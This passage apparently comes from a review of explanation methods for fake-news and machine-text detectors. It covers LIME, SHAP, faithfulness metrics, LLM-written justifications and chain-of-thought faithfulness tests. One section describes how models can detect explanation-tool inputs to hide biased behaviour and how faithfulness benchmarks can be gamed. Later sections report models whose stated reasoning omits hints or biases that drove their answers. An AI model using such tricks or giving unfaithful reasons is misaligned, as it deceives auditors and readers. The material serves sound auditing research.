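SHAP did best on the LSTM, while integrated gradients did best on the CNN, where it was also by far the fastest. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every detector. They consider the differences between methods on each detector moderate and suggest choosing partly by computation and presentation. This seems fair for the LSTM, but on the CNN, integrated gradients had more than twice SHAP's comprehensiveness. SHAP may have been at a disadvantage because it used only 100 altered versions of each article, while LIME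 used about 1,000.

The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. Without random highlights for comparison, we can't tell whether LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.007 on the LSTM is better than chance. The formulas also use the probability that an article is true, whatever the detector's verdict. For an article the detector classifies as fake, removing the right words should raise this probability, which would give a good highlight a negative score. If the averages include articles classified as true and articles classified as fake, good results could partly cancel out. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this by measuring the probability of the class the model originally predicted.

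The dataset also gives detectors an obvious shortcut, since every true article comes from Reuters. One of the articles Siwek and colleagues use to illustrate their highlights includes a Reuters disclaimer. If a detector recognised true articles by such text, a method that highlighted that text would deserve high scores for faithfulness, but the detector might fail on true stories from other publishers.

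### Why scores from different models are not comparable

Siwek and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the LSTM and the CNN, because the scores depend on the classifier as well as the explanation. The CNN's higher comprehensiveness therefore doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why with two simple models that each add up four features. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. A perfectly faithful explanation ranks each model's features in that order. Removing them one at a time lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average drop of 0.75. For the second model, the average is 0.90. The second explanation is no more faithful than the first, but it scores higher because its model relies on fewer features.

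They propose finding the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for a given model and text, then reporting where the explanation falls between them. Without this range, a score of 0.25 might be nearly perfect for one model and poor for another. In their experiments, the adjustment changed many comparisons between models but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within one model. Finding the range is slow, taking about ten minutes on a fast processor for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly notes that sufficiency is useful for ranking methods but that high and low scores have no clear meaning on their own.

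### Explaining detectors of machine-written text

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested LIME, SHAP and Anchor on three detectors meant to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Anchor produces rules, such as "if the text contains 'delve', the detector will usually label it 'machine'". Detecting machine-generated text is useful for comparison because, as with subtle fake news, people don't know in advance which words should matter.

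One of their faithfulness tests ran the detectors on documents that mixed sentences by people with sentences by ChatGPT, so it didn't need to delete words. When a detector classified a document as machine-written, the explanation passed if its highest-scoring word came from a machine-written sentence. SHAP passed 69.2% of the time, Anchor 58.9% and LIME 54.6%. Random scores passed 56.5% of the time, and the difference between them and LIME was not statistically significant. The test assumes that a detector relies on sentences of the type it predicts, which is reasonable for an accurate detector but may not always hold.

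LIME was also unstable. When Schoenegger and colleagues ran it five times on the same document, the agreement between its scores was only 0.14, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A reader who reloaded a LIME explanation could see quite different words highlighted for the same verdict.

They then recruited 36 students with a background in computer science. The students saw some of a detector's decisions and predicted its decisions on other documents. After seeing explanations for the decisions they had seen, they made the predictions again. With LIME, their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4%. It rose from 75.5% to 77.8% with SHAP and from 69.4% to 69.9% with Anchor, but neither rise was statistically significant.

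Participants nevertheless rated LIME the most useful for understanding why the detector had made a decision, giving it 3.60 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.06 for SHAP and 2.57 for Anchor. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may have contributed, since LIME showed only ten words while SHAP scored every word. A short list may be easier to understand but leave out too much for readers to predict the detector's behaviour. The researchers advise against showing these explanations to untrained users of such detectors, but recommend SHAP for people inspecting a model. Highlights on news may affect readers differently.

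### Deleting words creates unnatural text

LIME, SHAP, and the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics all run the detector on texts with words removed. In an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great". The output may change because the word mattered or because such ungrammatical text was rare in the detector's training data.

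This problem is especially clear in the study of machine-written text. Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words at random made texts look more human to the detectors, probably by making them less coherent. In another test, masking ten random words lowered the detectors' accuracy by 51% on texts they had originally classified correctly. Masking the ten words with the highest scores lowered it by 50% for SHAP and 47% for LIME. Masking any ten words reduced accuracy so much that the test could hardly distinguish important words from random ones.

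The same problem may affect the results for the fake news LSTM. Its output fell by an average of over 0.4 as words were removed, but by less than 0.1 in the comprehensiveness test. If both measures removed the same number of words, the output must have dropped and then recovered as more words were blanked out. Siwek and colleagues acknowledge that blanks can distort a model's behaviour, particularly for LSTMs, so they recommend using their scores only for relative comparisons.

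Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) averages the output over possible replacements for a word instead of leaving a gap. This keeps the text natural but can underestimate the word's importance. For example, if "secret" is a likely replacement for "hidden", the headline keeps its tone and the output hardly changes. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses gentler versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which mask part of each word's numerical representation depending on the word's score.

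*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a model's output for a text with gaps depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the network's random starting values. It proposes training the model on such texts too, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. This helps developers building a new detector, but explanations of the retrained detector may not apply to one already in use. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers test explanations, describes other remedies, including filling gaps with values from the original data.

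Integrated gradients has a similar weakness, even though it doesn't delete individual words. It uses points between a blank text and the real one, which don't correspond to any actual words, so the network was not trained on them.

### Methods and measures disagree

Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicted diabetes for one patient. SHAP indicated that the patient's body mass index counted against the prediction, while integrated gradients indicated that it counted in favour. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work.

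Some disagreement is legitimate, because the methods define importance differently, as the example of the smaller of two numbers showed. But some comes from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines the methods in a controlled setting where the model had no reason to associate particular words or positions with a label. If a method consistently gave higher scores to words at the start of a text in that setting, for example, the pattern would reflect a bias of the method rather than a fact about the model.

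*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This would spare users contradictory highlights, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation, and the training changes the model being explained.

Measures of faithfulness disagree too. In the study of machine-written text, SHAP was clearly better than LIME on the mixed documents, but removing each method's top few words lowered accuracy slightly faster for LIME. The removal test favors methods that find words with a large immediate effect, while Shapley values average a word's effect over many combinations of words. Developers should therefore choose a measure that matches how people will use the explanation, and ideally report more than one.

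### Fooling LIME, SHAP and the measures

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the unnatural inputs. Their models made biased decisions on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanations described the harmless rule. A news platform could in principle use a detector that marks down complete articles about one political party but judges articles with missing words by their tone. Like the models trained to hide their attention to gender, this detector would produce innocent-looking highlights.

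Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack on models for lending and criminal justice. Measures based on altering the inputs failed to identify the misleading explanations in half of the tests, because they share LIME's and SHAP's assumptions. Their alternative uses only real cases. It finds the cases most similar on the features that an explanation ranks as most important, then checks whether the model gave them the same output. The correct explanation scored higher on this measure in all ten tests. The experiments used tables of data, so the measure would need adapting for news. It could also give a high score to an explanation that names a feature merely correlated with the one the model uses. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attack.

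A developer can also inflate the measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when words have been removed from a text and adjusts the model's output accordingly. On a dataset of medical trials, it raised the comprehensiveness score of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's F1 score of 58.2%. A platform could therefore report high faithfulness scores for meaningless explanations.

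The attacks require deliberate effort, so they don't show that LIME and SHAP mislead an honest developer who uses them to debug a detector. They matter more when a platform uses the explanations to defend itself against an accusation of bias. An outside auditor could then compare the detector's verdicts on complete, realistic articles that differ only in the party they mention, so that the detector couldn't use missing words to recognise the test.

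## Written justifications: how they are produced and judged

A written justification, unlike a highlight, gives reasons in ordinary sentences. Developers first produced these justifications by summarising fact-checkers' articles, and later by asking language models to argue from retrieved evidence. A newer approach also explains why the model is unsure. Nearly all the scores developers report measure how well the justifications are written or how well the evidence supports them, not how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning.

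### Summarising a fact-checker's article

The 2020 system by Atanasova and colleagues picked the most important sentences from a fact-checking article and presented them as the explanation. In one version, a single network learned to choose the sentences and predict the verdict at the same time.

Kotonya and Toni (2020) trained two separate models instead in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*. Their dataset, PUBHEALTH, has 11,832 health claims, each with a verdict, an article and a short text that serves as the journalist's explanation. The classifier ranks the article's sentences by their similarity to the claim and bases its verdict on the top five. The summariser writes new sentences from the whole article, without receiving the verdict.

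With separate training, the summary can draw on a passage that the classifier was not given, or even contradict the verdict. Kotonya and Toni left making the two agree to future work. Joint training makes agreement more likely because the two tasks share a network, but the verdict still need not depend on the chosen sentences. It can also make the verdicts worse. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both versions of Atanasova and colleagues' system on two other datasets. Joint training raised macro F1 from 0.444 to 0.451 on one but lowered it from 0.265 to 0.152 on the other.

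PUBHEALTH's reference explanations also have a problem. About a third of the items are news stories from the Associated Press and Reuters, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true, and the "explanations" for these are the stories' opening paragraphs. One claim is that families told US lawmakers about deaths from the drug heparin, and its explanation reports that a man who had lost his wife and son urged lawmakers to protect patients. The explanation adds detail but no reason to believe the story. A summariser trained on such examples partly learns to write news introductions.

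Wang and colleagues rejected PUBHEALTH as a test of timely detection because new claims have no fact-checking article to summarise. They instead used RAWFC, with 2,012 claims from Snopes, and LIAR-RAW, with 12,590 from PolitiFact. Each claim comes with up to 30 web reports, none of them from fact-checking sites or published after the fact-check.

### Arguing both sides from retrieved evidence

Web reports may be wrong, so Wang and colleagues designed their system, G-Defense, to compare the best case for a claim with the best case against it. One of their test claims is that the US Congress passed the 22nd Amendment to prevent Franklin D. Roosevelt from being re-elected.

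G-Defense first asks OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to split the claim into smaller ones. In this example, the smaller claims are that Congress passed the amendment and that its purpose was to prevent Roosevelt's re-election. GPT-3.5 then lists any smaller claims that depend on one another, and the system links each smaller claim to the original. The result is a graph of how the claims are related.

For each smaller claim, the system retrieves the five most similar sentences from the web reports and gives them to GPT-3.5 twice, once to get reasons the claim is true and once to get reasons it is false. GPT-3.5's argument against the claim about Roosevelt was that he died in 1945, before the amendment passed in 1947. Its argument in favour failed because it also stated that the amendment was meant for all future presidents.

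Flan-T5, a smaller language model that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled claims, then takes the graph and the arguments as input and predicts a verdict, in this case "half true". The system then gives GPT-3.5 the graph and this verdict, and prompts it to label each smaller claim and write a short rationale for the verdict. GPT-3.5 labelled the first smaller claim true and the second false. The user sees these labels, the arguments that match them and the rationale.

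The design assumes that the correct side will usually have better evidence and therefore a better argument. Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rate the arguments from 1 to 5. When Llama 3.1 wrote the arguments about true claims, the correct side averaged 4.33 for soundness and the wrong side 3.57. This supports the assumption, but the wrong side still scored above the middle of the scale. A model better at arguing for falsehoods might narrow the gap.

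The arguments affect the verdicts. When GPT-3.5 wrote a single analysis of each smaller claim instead of two opposing ones, macro F1 on RAWFC fell from 0.657 to 0.559. It fell by about the same amount when GPT-3.5 wrote the arguments without retrieved evidence.

The final explanation is less closely tied to the verdict. Flan-T5 outputs one label for the whole claim, without separate judgements of its parts. GPT-3.5 adds those judgements afterwards, when it is given the verdict to justify. The graph is therefore a second model's reconstruction, although Wang and colleagues describe it as showing the reasoning behind the verdict. If Flan-T5 had wrongly chosen "true", GPT-3.5 would have been prompted to justify that instead. Wrong verdicts would occur fairly often, since macro F1 averaged only 0.643 on RAWFC and 0.316 on LIAR-RAW, which has six labels.

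### Explaining from memory

In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) present a detector that produces a verdict and an explanation together, from the claim alone. They argue that searching for evidence slows a system down and can introduce errors.

Kong and colleagues first trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on claims with verdicts and explanations written by people. They then compared its verdicts with the original model's and found that training had corrected some wrong verdicts but made some right ones wrong. From these two groups, they calculated steering vectors, which are directions in the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. During writing, the method shifts those numbers towards the direction associated with corrections or away from the one associated with new mistakes. A program then removes passages of the explanation that fit the chosen direction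 badly.

Steering raised macro F1 on RAWFC from 0.606 to 0.650, about the same as G-Defense, and needed only 465 of these claims. Before steering, Llama 2 did much better when trained with explanations and no evidence (0.606) than with evidence and no explanations (0.449). But for Qwen 3, a newer model, evidence was more useful than explanations (0.632 against 0.584), so the results don't show that detectors can generally do without evidence.

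Kong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the verdict and doesn't contradict itself or its context. This is useful, but an explanation can meet that definition without reporting what produced the verdict. Their detector, REFLEX, also retrieves no sources for readers to check. They acknowledge that the model's knowledge can become outdated. If someone asked about a fire that happened yesterday, REFLEX could only write a plausible guess.

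### Explaining why the model is unsure

Fact-checkers often have to reconcile sources that disagree, and a justification written to support one verdict can hide the disagreement. A score such as "73% confident" shows some doubt but not where it comes from. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) built CLUE to explain the doubt in words.

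CLUE starts with the probabilities *p* that a language model gives to three verdicts, "supports", "refutes" and "neutral", and calculates their entropy:

*u* = −Σ *p* log *p*

If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, *u* is 0.39. If they are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, it is 0.86. The maximum is 1.10, when all three verdicts are equally likely.

Suppose the claim is that a bridge cost £40 million. One passage gives the same figure, and another puts the final bill at £52 million. CLUE uses attention weights from the model's last layer to find strongly connected pairs of phrases in different texts, such as "cost £40 million" in the claim and "final bill of £52 million" in the second passage. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreement, disagreement or unrelated. CLUE then puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt, and the original model generates a verdict and an explanation of how these pairs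 affect its certainty. The explanation might be that the first passage supports the claim but the higher final bill in the second leaves some doubt. A reader could then check whether the lower figure was an early estimate.

A second version of CLUE also sharply reduces the model's attention to all other words while it writes. This helped the model keep to the selected pairs, but even in the best results, the explanations mentioned only 44% of the pairs that CLUE had supplied, and 20% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those supplied. A reader could therefore miss a conflict that CLUE had found.

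People rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful and informative than those from a prompt that only asked the model to point out conflicts. Sun and colleagues also tested a form of faithfulness, which is unusual in this area. They inserted words into the input and checked whether the explanations tended to mention the ones that changed the model's uncertainty. CLUE's correlation was weak, at best 0.10, but the simpler prompt's was always negative.

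### Word overlap

ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summarisation, compares a generated text with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Each can be expressed as an F1 score.

Suppose a journalist wrote "The mayor did not close the school" and a model wrote "The mayor did close the school". All six of the model's words appear in the journalist's sentence, and six of the journalist's seven words appear in the model's. The ROUGE-1 score is therefore 0.92, although the sentences have opposite meanings. ROUGE-L is also 0.92, and ROUGE-2 is 0.73.

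Kotonya and Toni trained one summariser on health claims and another on claims about other subjects. The health summariser had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.323 and the general one 0.314, while copying the first three sentences of the article scored 0.290. These small differences are weak evidence of which explanation would help a reader. One false claim was that, under Obamacare, Medicare would cover hospital care for people aged 76 and over only if their primary care doctor admitted them. The general summariser correctly wrote that nothing in the law requires this. The health summariser, despite its higher average score, wrote a muddled passage about deductibles and age limits.

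### Three kinds of coherence

Kotonya and Toni accepted that ROUGE was an incomplete measure and defined three further properties based on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The examples below use the invented claim "Every pool in the city was shut on Monday".

| Property | Requirement | Explanation that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global coherence | Every sentence entails the claim | "A strike shut every pool in the city on Monday. No city pool opened at any time on Monday." |
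| Weak global coherence | No sentence contradicts the claim | "A strike shut every pool in the city on Monday. The lifeguards wanted higher pay." |
| Local coherence | No two sentences contradict each other | "The Park Road pool in the city opened on Monday. Forty people swam there before noon." |

The last explanation is a good reason to reject the claim, but it fails both kinds of global coherence because its first sentence contradicts the claim. To allow for this, Kotonya and Toni treated the relation as neutral when an explanation contradicted a false claim. A good refutation can then have weak global coherence, but not strong. They made no adjustment when an explanation supported a false claim, so an explanation for the wrong verdict could meet all three requirements.

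Five people judged explanations of 25 claims, and three programs trained to recognise entailment and contradiction judged explanations of the whole test set. The table shows the percentage of explanations that had each property, with the range across the three programs.

| Explanations | Judged by | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' | People | 77% | 98% | 66% |
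| Journalists' | Programs | 1–9% | 76–88% | 52–55% |
| General summariser's | People | 54% | 89% | 58% |
| General summariser's | Programs | 0–8% | 76–89% | 48–51% |
| Health summariser's | People | 60% | 77% | 59% |
| Health summariser's | Programs | 1–8% | 76–90% | 60–65% |

Kotonya and Toni conclude that the programs are a reliable substitute for people in judging weak global coherence and local coherence but a poor one for strong global coherence, though they say a larger study would have to confirm this. The percentages for the first two properties are fairly close, but the comparisons between systems don't match. People rated the journalists' explanations the most locally coherent, whereas all three programs gave the health summariser's the highest scores. On weak global coherence, people scored the general summariser 12 points above the health summariser, while each program's scores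 for the two differed by less than one point. A developer who used the programs to choose between the summarisers could easily choose differently from the human judges.

The human judgements are also unreliable. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50% agreement, the judges agreed 53% of the time about the general summariser's explanations and 68% of the time about the health summariser's. Their questions differed from the programs' task, too. One asked what verdict a person would give after reading the entire explanation, which doesn't require every sentence to entail the claim.

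### Language models as judges

Recent papers often use a language model to rate explanations instead. Wang et al. and Kong et al. both used OpenAI models to score explanations from 1 to 5 on misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability. With these ratings, a well-argued explanation can score well even if it shares few words with a journalist's, but the ratings have other problems.

Both papers judge whether an explanation is misleading by whether it agrees with the claim's correct label, so the score depends heavily on whether the detector's verdict was right. An accurate account of how the detector reached a wrong verdict would count as misleading, while an invented reason for a right verdict might not.

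Style seems to affect the score too. On LIAR-RAW, an older system that extracts sentences from reports gave verdicts about as close to the correct labels as the newer systems did. But its explanations scored 3.64 for misleadingness (lower is better), compared with 2.02 for G-Defense. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the disjointed text. Such text may well confuse readers, but then the score mixes clarity with accuracy.

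A high score for informativeness evidently doesn't mean that anyone has traced the information to a source. On RAWFC, REFLEX scored 4.88 without any evidence to draw on, while G-Defense scored 4.60 and GPT-3.5 scored 4.46 when it was given the correct verdict. GPT-3.5 also both wrote and judged G-Defense's explanations, and it may score its own style more highly.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings with those of five people on 30 claims and found broadly the same pattern across systems. The people agreed poorly on the scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36 for misleadingness and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the other three qualities. They agreed much better on how the systems ranked, with Kendall's *W* between 0.64 and 0.79 out of 1. Such ratings may therefore be good enough to identify the better of two systems, but a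 score of 4.6 means little on its own. The ranking was probably also easier to agree on because the extracted sentences were so clearly worse to read.

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps a second model. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to decide whether a document supports a statement and to explain its decision. They call this support faithfulness, though other researchers call it groundedness. The model outperformed larger ones, including GPT-5.2, on 12 tasks. During training, they rewarded an explanation if it helped a weaker model reach the right answer. This discourages vague explanations, but an explanation that only stated the answer might also earn the reward. The reward also doesn't depend on why the first model made its decision.

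### What goes wrong in the text

Average ratings don't show what kinds of mistakes explanations contain. For CANDY, the Chinese benchmark, Guo and colleagues had 11 language models each explain their verdicts on 2,000 claims. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with evidence from fact-checking sites and found flaws in 4,891 of them (22%).

The most common flaw was fabrication, with 1,703 cases in which a model made up facts or sources. In another 1,340 cases, the model contradicted known facts. Other explanations drew broad conclusions from thin evidence, gave too little information or misread the claim. For example, many models treated the statement that there is "no conclusive evidence" that smartphones cause brain cancer as a claim that they do. Rephrasing claims as questions reduced GPT-4o's fabrication rate to 14% on claims that had previously caused errors, perhaps because a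 question is less likely to prompt the model to agree.

CANDY counts 4,891 flawed explanations, of which 4,463 (91.2%) came with wrong verdicts and 428 (8.8%) with right ones. The paper's text wrongly describes 91.2% as the share of wrong verdicts that had flawed explanations, and 8.8% as the share of right verdicts that did. The share of right verdicts with flawed explanations could be as low as 2.4%, depending on how many of the remaining verdicts were right.

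Guo and colleagues take the difference between the two figures as evidence that flawed explanations harm fact-checking. But the annotators looked for conflicts with the evidence, and an explanation that defends a wrong verdict will nearly always contain one, so the figures don't show that bad reasoning caused the wrong verdicts. The 428 other cases are more worrying for readers, because checking the verdict wouldn't expose the flaw. In 132 of them, the model fabricated something.

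The models in CANDY are from 2025 or earlier and explained their verdicts without searching the web. Searching should reduce fabrication, at least if the model cites what it finds.

### Reasons and links from chatbots

Many people now ask chatbots to check posts. On X, they can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, usually answers publicly within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of about 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

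Wack and Warren collected a sample of such requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the answers. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. An answer such as "multiple reports confirm this" sounds like a justification but gives the reader nothing to check. The percentages may be somewhat inaccurate, because the human check they describe covered Claude's classification of the verdicts, not of the sources.

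Grok-3's verdicts may be better than the reasons it gives for them. Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The sample was small, and even the professionals often disagreed. But if Grok's verdicts are about as good as one fact-checker's, its main disadvantage is that most of its answers don't show readers where to look.

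A link to a source isn't always much help. *ShareChat* (2025), which collects chatbot conversations on all sorts of subjects, counted 40,624 references to X in its Grok conversations, more than three times as many as to Wikipedia, the next most common source. If Grok's fact-checks are similar, a reader who doubts a post on X may get a link to another post on X, possibly one repeating the same rumour.

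*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) evaluates AI-written drafts for Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. The prompt for the search step requires the model to look for evidence for and against the post, describe how each page it links to bears on the post's claims, and return an empty list if the evidence is insufficient. Anyone can then compare each description with the linked page, which makes groundedness much easier to check, but not faithfulness.

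## Whether a written justification states the model's own reasons

A language model writes a justification as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Its training rewards explanations that read well or resemble human-written ones, whether or not the stated reasons produced the verdict. When the verdict comes first, as in G-Defense, the model only has to write something that supports it.

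Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning can then influence the verdict, but it doesn't have to. The model still receives the claim as input, so a word in the claim can push it directly towards "false" while the written steps discuss something else.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers have tested. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the factors that drove the decision. It has causal faithfulness if the decision depended on the written text. A justification that the model writes after the verdict can't be causally faithful, but it can still name the factors that drove the verdict.

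Researchers can't observe a model's true reasons directly, so they change the input, the reasoning or the model itself and see how this affects the answer. Most of these tests used general reasoning tasks, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how fact-checking systems behave.

### Inserting a word that changes the verdict

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) introduces the counterfactual test. A tester inserts a word or short phrase into the input. If the model's answer changes, the insertion influenced it, so the explanation of the new answer should mention the insertion.

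Suppose a detector checks the invented claim "The council sold the town library to a hotel company" against the minutes of a public meeting, which record a vote of nine to four for the sale. The detector labels the claim true and cites the vote. A tester then adds one word, making the claim "The council quietly sold the town library to a hotel company", and the detector labels it false. Its new justification is that the minutes record a decision to sell but don't show that the sale went through.

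This justification is grounded and sensible. But it applies equally to the original claim, which the detector had rated true, so it can't explain why the verdict changed. Only the word "quietly" can explain that, and the justification doesn't mention it, so the detector fails the test. It would have passed if its justification had cited the councillors' public vote as evidence that they did not sell the library quietly.

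Passing the test would prove less than failing it. The detector might have learned that "quietly" is common in false stories about officials, and mentioned the public vote only because that made a plausible sentence. The tester could check by altering the minutes to record a vote behind closed doors. If the detector still judged the story false, the public vote was probably not the reason for its verdict.

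Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5-base, a small language model, on three datasets. In e-SNLI, the dataset closest to fact-checking, the model must decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. One sentence described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the model judged that this left open whether "a tall person in a suit" was correct. When the researchers changed the suit from black to blue, the model switched its answer to "contradiction" and gave the explanation that a man is not a tall person.

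The researchers tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, and also insertions generated by a second model. In the worst case on e-SNLI, they found an insertion that changed the answer for 67% of the test items, and 55% of the resulting explanations did not mention it. The test therefore exposed unfaithful explanations for 37% of all items. The highest figures on the other datasets were 52% for identifying sentences that violate common sense and 59% for answering commonsense questions.

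Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. A more thorough search for insertions would find more failures, and the test covers only explanations for answers that changed. An insertion might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence. The researchers expect this to be rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion anyway.

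They also compared four designs, which differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was based on the answer. None consistently produced the most faithful explanations. Models that explained an answer they already had did slightly better in most cases, so asking a detector for its reasons before its verdict doesn't ensure that it gives its actual reasons.

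T5-base is tiny by current standards, but researchers have since applied the same test to larger models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a GPT model to write 20 natural-sounding insertions for each item and tried to reduce the failures by having models criticise and revise their own explanations.

### Rebuilding the input from the reasons

The second test by Atanasova and colleagues checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the same answer. The tester builds a new input from the explanation and gives it to the model, and the explanation fails if the answer changes.

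In one case, the model had to compare a description of people talking outside a building with the sentence "The people are having a chat before going into the work building". It classified the description as neither supporting nor contradicting the sentence, and its written justification was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The testers turned this justification into a new pair of sentences, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model classified the first as supporting the second, which contradicts its earlier justification.

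On e-SNLI, the testers could convert only 39% to 45% of the explanations, because the method relies on templates such as "X is the same as Y", and 17% to 24% of the converted explanations failed. On the common-sense task, they could convert every explanation, and 23% to 40% failed. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that the hand-written rules suit these two datasets and don't carry over to others. A justification of several sentences about a council's minutes would be much harder to convert.

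*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) avoids templates by using the explanation itself as the input. A model answers the question from the explanation alone, possibly with some words blanked out. It then makes the fewest edits to the explanation needed to support a different answer, and answers again from the edited version. One of the datasets, fm2, is probably FoolMeTwice, a collection of claims for fact-checking.

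This test is easier to apply to news, but it sets a different standard. If the library justification contains a clear argument that the sale never went through, a model given only that justification will answer "false", and it will answer "true" if someone reverses the argument. The detector could therefore pass even if the word "quietly" had determined its original verdict.

### Planting a hint

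In a hint test, the tester adds a cue that suggests an answer, such as "I'm fairly sure this story is fake" in the request about the library. If the verdict changes from true to false, the tester checks whether the written reasoning shows any sign that the user's opinion mattered. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports tests of this kind, in which the models did not always mention the hint.

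The models most often tested this way are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were much more faithful than models without this training. However, the comparison used only one benchmark of exam questions and one type of hint, a user's opinion that the model might adopt to please the user. A detector that reports the influence of the user's opinion might still fail to mention the influence of the outlet's name.

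Hints are also artificial, and some researchers have looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether the library closed before the vote, and "yes" again when asked whether it closed after. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a bias toward "yes" may explain both answers better than the model's written reasoning does. Reasoning models did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful.

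The result can also depend on which text the tester searches. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares what reasoning models write while thinking with what they write in their answers. *Lie to Me* cites a finding that the thinking may be more faithful than the answer. This would help an auditor with access to both, but news readers usually see only the final justification.

### Influences that nobody planted

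A tester who inserts a hint already knows which influence to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated method for finding influences that nobody has thought of in advance. The paper applies it to seven language models making decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions.

A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might affect decisions, such as gender or formal writing. It then produces two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without. If the attribute has no effect, each version should do better in about half of the pairs where the decisions differ. The method reports a hidden bias if one version does significantly better and the model making the decisions cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where its decision changed. Simply repeating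 the attribute doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion to one loan application changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although the finances were identical. In the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while in the approval it treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

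The reasons in both decisions are about money, and either would look reasonable on its own. A news detector could likewise treat anonymous sources as a fatal weakness in a story about one party and as normal journalism in a story about another.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without citing gender. The method also found influences that earlier studies had not looked for, such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish. These effects are small, and for a third of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues detected, the 95% confidence interval included zero.

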